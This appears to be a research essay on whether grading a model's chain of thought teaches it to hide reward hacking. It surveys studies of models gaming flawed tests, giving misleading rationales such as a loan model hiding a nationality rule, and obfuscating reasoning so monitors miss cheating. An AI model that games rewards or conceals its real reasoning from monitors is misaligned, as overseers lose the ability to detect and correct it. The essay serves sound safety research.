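The formula also gives an exact answer to how the text and the computation come apart. The reward for an attempt is a sum of one term that depends on the answer and one that depends on the reasoning. Once we fix the reasoning, the second term is the same for every answer and drops out:

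$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x, c)\, e^{R_{\text{out}}(y)/\beta}$

Here π* is the model at the optimum. This expression does not contain λ, so the process reward does not affect what the model does after writing its reasoning. It only changes which reasoning the model writes.

In the example, reasoning is "clean" if the process grader gives it full marks. The starting model writes clean reasoning 70% of the time, and 14% of those clean attempts are hidden shortcuts. After training on outcomes alone, 52% of the reasoning is clean, and 31% of the clean attempts are hidden shortcuts. After training on both rewards, 89% of the reasoning is clean, but 31% of the clean attempts are still hidden shortcuts, so clean reasoning is no more trustworthy than after training on outcomes alone.

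The example only partly supports Kokotajlo's claim that the mixture is less safe than rewarding outcomes alone. The mixture produces more hidden shortcuts (28% against 16%) but fewer shortcuts in total (39% against 64%). The total matters too, because someone harmed by a faulty program may not care whether the model admitted taking a shortcut.

Which effect matters more depends on how many of the disclosed shortcuts a monitor catches. Suppose it blocks a fraction k of them and none of the hidden ones. Out of 100 attempts, 16.1 + 48.3(1 − k) shortcuts get through after outcome-only training and 27.7 + 11.2(1 − k) after mixed training. More get through after mixed training if k is above about 0.69, and fewer if k is below that, as with a poor monitor or none.

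The case against the mixture becomes weaker still if the system retries whenever the monitor blocks an attempt. Even with a perfect monitor, 31% of the accepted programs are hidden shortcuts under either kind of training, and with an imperfect monitor the mixture does better. The harm in this case is that developers learn less about the cheating. If the model discloses cheating in 48 of 100 attempts, someone will probably repair the tests, which removes the reward for both hidden and disclosed shortcuts. The problem looks smaller, and repair less urgent, if it discloses cheating in only 11. With a larger λ, there might be almost no disclosures.

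According to Korbak and colleagues, even when developers use the reasoning only to find flaws and then patch them, over many training runs they may keep the flaws that models exploit without saying so. This would favour the same hidden shortcuts as a direct reward, though more slowly.

### What the argument needs

The process reward can do this kind of damage only if the grader sees the text but not the computation, the model has another way to reach the answer, and the two rewards favour different texts. The example can be rerun with one of these conditions removed at a time.

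The process reward is a function of c alone, so a grader has to give identical texts the same score, even if the model planned honest work when it wrote one and a lookup table when it wrote the other. If the grader could see the computation and also gave hidden shortcuts a process reward of 0, shortcuts would fall to 20% in total under both rewards, and 75% of them would still be disclosed. Hidden shortcuts would end at 12% if the grader gave them half marks, compared with 28% if it gave them full marks. The damage therefore depends on the gap between the grader's scores for admitting a shortcut and for concealing it. In practice, a developer can narrow that gap by letting the grader read the code too, as long as the shortcut leaves traces there that the grader recognises.

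The same problem arises when an automated monitor reads whole attempts and the developer penalises whatever it flags. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may later fail to detect reward hacking. In the coding example, a reader catches 75% of shortcuts at first and 29% by the end, although neither the reader nor the standard has changed. Hu and colleagues replace the penalty with a method that uses the monitor's flags to direct what the model learns from bad attempts into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training.

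The model may have no other route to the answer. If the hidden shortcut is removed from the example and the other two attempts keep their original ratio of two to one, outcome reward alone leads to shortcuts 58% of the time. Adding the process reward cuts that to 16%, and the model discloses every shortcut it takes. Process feedback does what its early supporters hoped in this case, because the model can't benefit from cheating without disclosing it.

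That might describe a hard task on which the model cannot work out the shortcut without writing. But needing to write something doesn't mean needing to write something a grader will recognise. A euphemism such as "handle the known cases directly" can help the model develop its plan and still get full marks, and it counts as a hidden shortcut in the formula. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use written reasoning much as people use language. The KL penalty helps preserve that habit, because giving words private meanings usually means using them in ways that are improbable under the starting model.

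A partial need for the text has an intermediate effect. Suppose the model can attempt the lookup table without planning it in writing, but gets some outputs wrong and passes only half the tests. The hidden shortcut's total reward drops from 2 to 1.5, and about 52% of shortcuts remain disclosed under both rewards. In general, concealment spreads at the expense of disclosure when

$\lambda\,\Delta R_{\text{proc}} > -\Delta R_{\text{out}}$

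where Δ means the reward for the hidden shortcut minus the reward for the disclosed one. The left side is what the model gains in the process score by leaving the admission out. The right side is what it loses in the outcome score by working without the note.

The remaining condition is that the rewards conflict. Suppose the developer fixes the tests, so that an honest program gets an outcome reward of 1 and either kind of shortcut gets 0. Keep the process grader as it was, fooled by every hidden shortcut. The results are:

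| Training with repaired tests | Intended method | Disclosed shortcut | Hidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Both | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Honest work now scores highest on both rewards, and mixing them does no significant harm. Hidden shortcuts fall from 10% of attempts to about 2% with or without the process reward. Honest work often scores highest on school maths problems too, so good results from mixed feedback on them are weak evidence of how it would work on tasks where cheating earns a higher score.

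Even when the rewards agree, however, the reasoning may not be faithful. Suppose a model sometimes solves a sum by following its written steps, and at other times computes the answer internally and writes the same steps without using them. Both kinds of attempt earn the same rewards, so training leaves their ratio unchanged and makes the reasoning neither more nor less faithful.

The conflict can also arise by accident, from a process reward that has nothing to do with cheating. If the only process reward is a small penalty on length, and the sentence admitting the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.3, the share of shortcuts that the model discloses in the example falls from 75% to 62%. The model can pass the tests without writing that sentence, and leaving it out avoids the penalty.

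Reversing the process reward, so that the model earns a point for admitting to a shortcut, can teach it to take shortcuts in order to admit to them. A grader that sees only text can reward an admission, but it cannot reward the honesty of an attempt that had nothing to admit. If a disclosed shortcut earns a process reward of 1 and the other two kinds of attempt earn 0, the model ends up disclosing 96% of its shortcuts, but shortcuts make up 91% of all its attempts. A reward for disclosure needs some protection against this incentive.

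The formula also assumes that training finds every high-reward kind of attempt, but a real algorithm can reinforce only the attempts it samples. Yan and Hewitt sampled attempts in groups of eight. If the hidden shortcut has a starting probability of 10%, it will appear in 57% of such groups, but if it starts at 0.1%, it will appear in fewer than 1%. The starting probabilities therefore affect how quickly concealment appears as well as how common it finally becomes.

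The formula also treats each kind of attempt as separately adjustable, but in a real model the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training a model to stop writing about cheating might make it cheat less, or it might only stop the writing. The formula cannot predict which will happen, but experiments can test it. Some researchers have created the conflict deliberately. For example, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares a task reward alone with the same reward plus a bonus for making a monitor reject the reasoning.

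### Measuring what the reward selects

In a real training run, where nobody has a neat list of attempts with known rewards, researchers can label a sample of attempts for a trait, such as mentioning a shortcut, and check whether attempts with the trait receive higher rewards than attempts without it.

Biologists have a formula for this. The geneticist George Price showed how to split the change in a population's average trait into two parts, which *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) writes as

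$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \langle w\,\Delta z \rangle$

Here z is the value of the trait and w is fitness, meaning relative success in leaving copies. The covariance term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The other term is transmission, meaning changes between parent and offspring. Researchers usually apply the equation to numerical traits such as height, but Mann's *The Price Equation Since Price* derives a version for categories, which describes how the distribution of types changes. The three kinds of attempt in the coding example are such types.

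For reinforcement learning, think of the model's attempts as the population and reward as the source of fitness. Let z be 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if it does not. For the optimum calculated above, the correspondence is exact. As 1/β rises from zero, which lets training move the model further from its starting point, the frequency of the trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the total reward:

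$\dfrac{d\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(z, R_{\text{out}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, R_{\text{proc}})$

Covariances add, so we can see how much of the pressure on each trait comes from each reward. At the start of training in the coding example, they are:

| Trait | Covariance with outcome reward | Covariance with process reward | Sum (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut | +0.12 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
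| Mentions a shortcut | +0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.06 |

The mixture selects against mentioning shortcuts twice as strongly as it selects against taking them, and it selects for hidden shortcuts from the start. This happens if attempts that leave out the admission get more reward on average, even if nobody intended it and the model has no wish to deceive.

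These figures describe only the start of training. By the time β has fallen to 0.5, honest attempts earn less than average, because hidden shortcuts have become common enough to raise the average. The covariance between taking a shortcut and the total reward has risen from −0.06 to +0.05, while the covariance for mentioning one is still negative. If measured only at the start, the mixture would have seemed to discourage shortcuts.

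Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked on it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they report tests of the framework across several training pipelines. They hope such measurements will help researchers compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the discussion, such as Kokotajlo's comment. To test that comment, researchers would measure whether the process reward selects against candid reasoning in a given run, and whether the outcome reward still selects for the shortcut that the reasoning no longer mentions.

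Pooling all the attempts and correlating a trait with reward can mislead. Suppose a model mentions shortcuts mostly on hard problems, where rewards are low whatever it writes. Mentioning a shortcut will then correlate with low reward, even if nobody penalises the mention. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* separates selection between groups from selection among the individuals within each group, and the same split is useful here. Yan and Hewitt's algorithm subtracts the average reward for each question, which removes differences between questions from the advantage, so the covariance that matters for training is the one among attempts at the same question.

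A more stubborn difficulty is that someone has to recognise a hidden shortcut to count it, and by definition the reasoning doesn't reveal it. For their experiments, Yan and Hewitt solved this by giving each task two outcome rewards, one that measures what the task asked for and a flawed one that the model trains on. In their coding task, the flawed reward goes to programs that pass some of the tests and fail others. An attempt that scores higher on the flawed reward than on the true one counts as a hack, whatever its reasoning contains. Developers of ordinary training tasks seldom have a true reward to compare with, because they would train on it if they did.

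## Does rewarding only the answer keep the reasoning faithful?

Kokotajlo's claim compares two ways of training, so it depends partly on how faithful the reasoning is when developers reward only the answer. Also rewarding the reasoning could do more harm if answer-only training produces faithful reasoning than if that reasoning already leaves out information a monitor would want.

Rewarding only the answer should keep the reasoning faithful if the answer depends on the written reasoning and the reward doesn't otherwise change that reasoning, but neither condition always holds. When both hold, training reinforces the written steps that the answer needs, and the model gains nothing by making ungraded text presentable.

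### When the answer depends on the text

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) puts part of this argument into mathematics. Its models mark other models' solutions to maths problems. Each one writes a chain of thought, labels every step of the solution right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning or the step labels.

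Before the model writes anything, it has an internal representation of the problem and solution, which we can call h. Let c be its chain of thought, D whether the solution's final answer is correct, and L the true labels of the steps. Uncertainty comes in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. H(D | h) is how uncertain D remains to someone who knows h, and I(c; D | h) is how much of that uncertainty the chain of thought removes. If the model's verdicts are wrong a fraction e of the time, then

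$I(c; D \mid h) \ge H(D \mid h) - H_b(e)$

where $H_b(e)$ is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The model derives its verdict from h and c, so together they must determine D at least as well as the verdict does, and a verdict with error rate e leaves at most $H_b(e)$ bits of doubt. Another inequality extends this to the steps:

$I(c; L \mid h) \ge I(c; D \mid h) - H(D \mid L, h)$

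The last term is the uncertainty about the final answer that would remain even if someone knew which steps were right. In maths, it is usually close to zero.

Suppose h leaves D as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit, and the trained model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, which corresponds to 0.47 bits. The chain of thought must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the verdict. If the step labels determine the final answer, it must also contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. Now suppose wrong solutions have a telltale feature, such as an odd format, so that h alone is enough to guess D correctly 90% of the time. H(D | h) falls to 0.47 bits and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, so the model can be as accurate as before even if its reasoning contains no information about the steps.

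The guarantee also shrinks if training doesn't reduce the error rate, or if correct steps don't ensure a good outcome. Because it concerns information rather than meaning, a private code would satisfy it as well as plain English. Entropy also doesn't measure how hard a solution is to check. A solution's text determines whether it is correct, so if h preserved the whole text, H(D | h) would be zero even for a solution that was very hard to check. Fan and colleagues therefore have to assume that h does not determine the verdict.

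The experiments fit the argument reasonably well. After training on 3,200 solutions, a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3 that reasons at length improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first wrong step. A version that reasons more briefly improved from 63.8 to 77.7. When the briefer version had to give its labels without reasoning, the same reward improved its score by only 0.7 points. On records of agents using tools or searching for information, where a failed attempt may contain no obviously wrong step, the gains averaged between 2.5 and 5.4 points.

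Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned to tell whether a solution was wrong without properly checking where the error was. Two annotators examined 60 step-by-step judgements from a successfully trained model. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases, but in nine of those its explanation of the error was inaccurate.

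These models were learning to check steps, so the steps were unusually relevant to the reward. When Fan and colleagues instead rewarded the same kind of model for correct answers to maths problems, its score for finding wrong steps fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8. The results therefore suggest only that rewarding the answer can strengthen written checking when the answer depends on it.

### Answers that do not depend on it

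In April 2025, Anthropic published tests of whether two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, mention in their chain of thought the hints they use. Some hints were a professor's opinion, and others put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

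Anthropic suspected that the models had little use for their reasoning on these questions. If harder tasks taught a model to rely on its reasoning, it might also mention hints more often. To test this, the researchers used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems. Mentions of hints at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 41% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training produced no further improvement.

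Outcome reward alone can make reasoning more faithful, at least by the hint test, and the improvement carried over to questions unlike those in training. But after the gains leveled off, the model still left out the hint at least 72% of the time.

Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, a medical question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. A process reward that penalised mentioning the hint would have had almost nothing to suppress. For shortcuts this simple, rewarding only the answer does not protect the disclosures that Kokotajlo wants to preserve, because the model hardly makes any.

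Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to harder tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning, but it might need to write a plan to carry out a complicated exploit.

Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, used an even simpler shortcut. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, to recommend whether a bank should approve $5,000 loans. Each invented applicant had an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt asked the model to assess whether the applicant would repay, but the model was rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. It also received a smaller reward for the format of its response. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

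The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the applicant's details. One applicant was a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. When he was listed as Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern and recommended approval. When the researchers changed only his nationality, it called the risk of default relatively high and recommended rejection.

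The researchers also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. The model learned nearly all of them, but how often it cited the relevant attribute changed only modestly. Training made the model cite the attribute more often if citing it had tended to accompany correct recommendations before training, and less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Price's covariance term predicts this pattern, since training selects whatever text accompanies reward.

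The formula for the final probabilities also helps explain why the model didn't mention nationality. Outcome reward alone keeps the original ratio of disclosed to hidden shortcuts when both receive the same reward, and this model hardly ever cited nationality to begin with. Its earlier training as a polite assistant may have discouraged it from mentioning nationality, and the researchers caution that a different kind of model might do so more readily.

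Sometimes the model named the relevant attribute but still misled the reader. Under a rule that approved applicants whose expenses exceeded their income, it described a $90 surplus as leaving too little room for debt and a $940 deficit as insignificant. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a monitor would have to compare applications to notice that the model was applying the standard backwards. The study's automated judge read the explanations one at a time and counted ones like these as citing net income, so the study probably overestimates faithfulness.

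### Vestigial reasoning

The loan model used its written reasoning to reach a recommendation, even though that reasoning gave a false account of the decision. The researchers took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning the same, and asked the model for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality affected the recommendation through the favourable or unfavourable tone of the reasoning.

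One commenter thought the model had decided before it started to write, and that the text was just a convenient place to look up the decision. In a follow-up test, the researchers again changed the nationality but let the model add to its reasoning before it answered, and only 75% of the recommendations stayed the same.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which the trained model had to give its recommendation without writing any reasoning. The results from both sources are:

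| Test of the trained loan model | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal use | 99.5% follow the nationality rule |
| Nationality changed, reasoning kept | about 85% of recommendations unchanged |
| Nationality changed, reasoning kept but extendable | 75% of recommendations unchanged |
| No reasoning, original prompt | 73.6% follow the rule |
| No reasoning, prompt asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% follow the rule |

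With two possible recommendations, guessing would follow the rule about half the time. The model can therefore apply much of the rule without written reasoning, although it relies on that reasoning when it's available. The post attributes the remaining loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar set-up, since the model had never practised answering without reasoning. That is plausible, but the test can't rule out that the model also needs the written reasoning to apply part of the rule.

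Vestigial reasoning is text that training leaves in a model's chain of thought even though it doesn't contribute to the answer. It can persist because the update weights every token in an attempt by the same advantage. Suppose a model writes a paragraph about stable employment and then approves a Canadian applicant. The reward reinforces both the paragraph and the approval, whether or not the paragraph led to the approval. If the model later learns to make the decision without the paragraph, attempts with and without it earn the same reward, so the reward creates no pressure to remove it.

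The same idea could explain Anthropic's plateau. Early in training, a model that writes down the hint may be more likely to choose the hinted answer, so mentions of the hint accompany higher rewards and become more common. Once the model can use the hint in a single pass through its layers, mentioning it no longer affects the reward, so disclosure stops rising at whatever level it has reached. The post presents this as a hypothesis, and the loan experiment tests only part of it.

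Vestigial text can be true. A model may write "I will return the expected outputs" and then do so, although it would have done the same without the sentence. Such a disclosure helps a monitor, but the model writes it only out of habit. The habit can persist indefinitely under outcome reward alone, whereas a process reward that penalises the disclosure could easily remove it. This supports Kokotajlo's comparison, provided the model had the habit of disclosing in the first place.

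A commenter on the post expected a length penalty to remove most vestigial reasoning. The author agreed but said the penalty would itself be a form of process supervision. In the loan task it would probably leave no reasoning at all, and in other tasks it might train the model to pack hidden meanings into fewer words. The author thought even vestigial reasoning might be worth keeping because it gives some clue to what the model used to consider.

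### How often the reasoning becomes idle

The loan rule was deliberately trivial. Yu and colleagues studied a wider range of problems with two measures. One is their truncation score, CIR, which stands for the causal importance of reasoning. The other is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), which tests whether an outside reader can get the answer from the text alone. The researchers remove explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning, leaving c′, and ask another language model what answer it leads to, once with the question x and once without:

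$\mathrm{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(x, c') = \hat{y}(c') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

Here ŷ is the answer the reader gives. Reasoning can score well on one measure and badly on the other, just as it can be legible without being faithful. SR is also lenient, since a reader can reach the answer from a text that omits some of the steps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the model had more or less settled on its answer before it began to reason. In a puzzle about rearranging a matrix, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. For futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B's entire reasoning ended up being "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from the prompt.

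To find out whether the puzzles needed reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained more copies of Qwen to answer directly. On puzzles where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the ones that reasoned. The copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate on puzzles where either measure had ended high. Outcome reward seems to have let the reasoning deteriorate mainly where it wasn't helping, as the argument from necessity would predict.

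Both measures reliably rose on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Smaller improvements in accuracy often came with less informative text. Whether the scores rose or fell on a puzzle, their values at the start of training helped predict their values at the end, so the outcome depended on the model's initial behavior as well as on the task.

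Other studies disagree about whether training on answers alone usually helps or hurts. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that it can improve monitorability even when that isn't a goal. It attributes the improvement mainly to the model's reasoning patterns becoming narrower and more predictable, which may make the reasoning easier to monitor without bringing it closer to the underlying computation. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) trained models that take both images and text, and found that faithfulness generally declined as they were trained for accuracy. More varied training data did not prevent the decline.

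*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also found lower monitorability on harder tasks, and Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder. These results suggest that difficulty doesn't always make a model put more of its reasoning into words. A model can need its text for the hard part of a question and still use a hint without mentioning it, as with the patient's sex in the medical diagnoses.

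### When the reward differs from the request

Yan and Hewitt asked what happens to monitorability when a developer rewards the wrong outcome without realising it. Each of their three tasks has the pair of rewards described earlier, a true one and a flawed, or misspecified, one:

| Task | What the prompt asks for | What the misspecified reward favours | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
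| Length | an answer within a word limit | an answer over the limit | 100% |
| Judging | fair scores for two responses | a score of 0.9 for the response labelled as Gemini's | 93–100% |
| Coding | a program that passes all ten tests | a program that passes some tests and fails others | 59–67% |

The judging task used pairs of responses that people had liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude, so the true reward favoured equal scores. The word limits were set so that 90% of each model's ordinary answers already fell within them, which made hacking rare at the start.

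They trained two copies of each of three open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3-Nano. Both copies saw the same prompts, but one was trained on the misspecified reward and the other, the control, on the true reward. The controls never hacked the length or judging tasks, but on coding they produced the same kind of partial failure in 11–15% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the monitor. It read the prompt, the stated aim and the chain of thought, but not the final answer, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing some other aim. On average it flagged only 18% of the hacks.

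Since a monitor could raise that figure by flagging everything, Yan and Hewitt also scored it on its false alarms. One score is the share of attempts it flags from the model with the misspecified reward, multiplied by the share it leaves unflagged from the control. A perfect monitor would score 1, and this one averaged 0.17. The other score looks at individual hacks:

$\min\left(1, \dfrac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hack})}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{T_m \, T_c}$

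R is the share of hacks attributable to the misspecified reward. Bürger and colleagues use the same kind of correction for hints. $T_m$ is the share of honest attempts that the monitor leaves unflagged in the misspecified model, and $T_c$ is the share of all attempts it leaves unflagged in the control. The average was 0.13.

The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for. In the length task, a model could write about keeping within the limit and then give an answer three times too long. In the judging task, its reasoning rarely mentioned any preference for Gemini. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The monitor did better when the reasoning still contained a draft of the program, because it could check the draft for errors. A stronger monitor helps only when there is something in the reasoning to find, and on the judging task GPT-5.6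 Luna caught no more hacks than the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

This failure also occurred without the obvious contradiction between prompt and reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, average scores on the length task fell slightly further, although gpt-oss-120b became easier to monitor. It listed more topics to cover, and the monitor treated the long list as a sign of a long answer.

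A further test showed that reasoning can contribute to a hack without alerting a monitor. Yan and Hewitt gave the trained models' reasoning to the original, untrained models and let them write the answers. On the length task, the untrained models went over the limit 85–93% of the time, because a long list of topics leads to a long answer whichever model writes it. The reasoning carried information the answer needed, as the argument for outcome reward predicts, but it didn't mention breaking the limit, which is a failure of monitorability more than of faithfulness. On the judging task, the untrained models often just copied a score already written in the reasoning.

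Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward seems to favour. They save some of the model's attempts during an initial training run, pick the five questions with the most varied rewards, and show another language model the attempts at those questions and their rewards. That model proposes eight descriptions of what earns a high reward. The researchers try each description in the untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most. Then they restart training from the original model.

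In the new run, half of the attempts at each question have the description of the reward in the prompt and half do not. The update treats all of them as responses to the plain prompt, so the model learns to write about the reward even when the prompt doesn't describe it. Both kinds of attempt are necessary. In early experiments, every prompt contained the description and nearly every attempt mentioned it, so mentioning it did not correlate with reward and training could not reinforce it.

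This raised the share of hacks that the monitor detected from 18% to 85%. The score that compares attempts from the misspecified model with attempts from the control rose in every task. Averaged over the three models, it changed as follows:

| Task | Ordinary training | With reward descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The coding models now wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution". The reward still came from the output alone, so candid reasoning can become more common without being graded. But the models mostly kept hacking, even as they disclosed it. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, largely because gpt-oss-120b stopped hacking the length task in about half of its attempts.

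It also caused false alarms. For the judging task, the true reward was inferred to favor a near tie regardless of quality. Models that learned to write this looked suspicious to the monitor even though they were doing what the researchers wanted. The score for individual hacks rose less, from 0.13 to 0.37, partly because of how it is calculated. A program that fails every test does not count as a coding hack, so the monitor's score falls when it correctly spots a model that tried to fail some tests but failed them all.

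The descriptions may be more useful than the reasoning they produce. One reads, "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini". A developer who saw that after the first run could fix the reward.

### How rewards for answers reach the reasoning

In all of these experiments, rewards affected the reasoning mainly by reinforcing whatever reasoning accompanied successful answers. Korbak and colleagues describe other ways that a reward computed without the reasoning can still put pressure on it.

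A model uses the same weights to generate its reasoning and its answer. If a developer rewards answers that sound helpful and penalises those that mention cheating, the model becomes less likely to mention cheating in its answers. It may also become less likely to mention cheating in its reasoning, because the weights are not cleanly divided between the two. The earlier calculation, in which outcome reward left the proportion of disclosed shortcuts at 75%, assumed that training could adjust the reasoning and the answer independently. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* confirmed in experiments that rewards on outputs can also affect the reasoning.

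The risk is greatest when the reward depends on how the answer reads. A preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would like better, teaches a model to sound acceptable in general, while a program that checks whether a number is correct does not. Many models train on both kinds of reward, so a developer who never grades the reasoning may still be teaching the model habits that make its reasoning more presentable.

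Raters' opinions of the reasoning can also affect a reward based only on answers, even if no grader reads the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Suppose human raters see a model's reasoning next to its answer, and they mark the answer down because the reasoning includes "the user is wrong, but I'll agree with them". The developer then trains a preference model on the ratings but shows it only the answers. The preference model learns to give higher rewards to the kinds of answer that came with reasoning the raters liked.

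Repairing training tasks can also make the reasoning less faithful, though more slowly, because developers who read the reasoning to find flawed tasks can fix only the flaws they notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 tasks reward a shortcut, and that the model discloses the shortcut on 60 of them and hides it on 40. The developers repair four fifths of the 60, which leaves 12 tasks with disclosed shortcuts and 40 with hidden ones. If the next model behaves the same way and the developers repeat the process, about 2 disclosed shortcuts and all 40 hidden ones remain.

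The number of tasks that reward cheating has fallen from 100 to about 42, which is real progress and a good reason to read the reasoning. But the share of these tasks on which the model discloses the shortcut has fallen from 60% to 6%, so nearly all the reward that later models earn for cheating comes from tasks where they don't disclose the shortcut in their reasoning.

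## What happens in experiments that reward the reasoning as well as the answer?

Models rewarded only for their answers already leave a lot out of their reasoning. Kokotajlo claims that rewarding the reasoning too makes this worse. The obvious test is to train copies of one model with and without the extra reward.

In an early experiment published in 2025, OpenAI found that penalising reward hacking in the reasoning led models to hide their intent while they continued hacking, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), cited by Yan and Hewitt, found that reasoning can become harder to monitor when the reward for it conflicts with the reward for the output.

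### Three tasks with flawed grading

Researchers at Qualcomm compared the two kinds of training in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They used three tasks in which a model could earn full task reward by cheating:

| Task | What the model should do | What the task reward checks | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | write a general Python program | two tests that the model can see | handle only those two tests |
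| Maths | solve a hard problem | the answer is either correct or negative | give any negative number |
| Formalisation | translate a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs | the translation compiles | submit a trivial statement that compiles |

As in Yan and Hewitt's study, a separate check showed which attempts were genuine. For coding, the check used a third test; for maths, it used the correct answer; and for formalisation, it used a language model to compare the translation with the original.

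The trained models had 7 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5 family. So did the monitor, which read the question and the reasoning but not the answer, and judged whether the model was cheating. Some models trained on the task reward alone. Others also earned a reward when the monitor saw no cheating, which makes this mixed feedback. A further set earned both of these rewards plus one for mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer. At the end of training, the averages over two or three runs were:

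| Task | Rewards | Monitor accuracy | Attempts that cheat | Genuine successes | Cheating the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | task | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% | 3–8% |
| Coding | task + monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% | 44–72% |
| Coding | task + monitor + mutual information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% | 0–11% |
| Maths | task | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% | 67–68% |
| Maths | task + monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% | 90–94% |
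| Maths | task + monitor + mutual information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% | 0–1% |
| Formalisation | task | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% | 69–84% |
| Formalisation | task + monitor | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 98% |
| Formalisation | task + monitor + mutual information | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% | 0–26% |

The last column shows missed cheating as a share of all attempts, calculated from the accuracy and cheating columns. It is usually a range because the monitor's errors include false alarms as well as missed cheating. Missed cheating is at most the total errors and at least the errors minus the attempts that did not cheat.

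On two of the tasks, monitoring worked badly even when nobody rewarded the reasoning. When models trained on the task reward alone, the monitor correctly judged about 32% of maths attempts and 16% of formalisation attempts. When they trained on the true reward, it correctly judged 90% and 79%. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the flawed task reward, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiments. Adding the monitor's reward lowered accuracy further, to 6% for maths and below 1% for formalisation.

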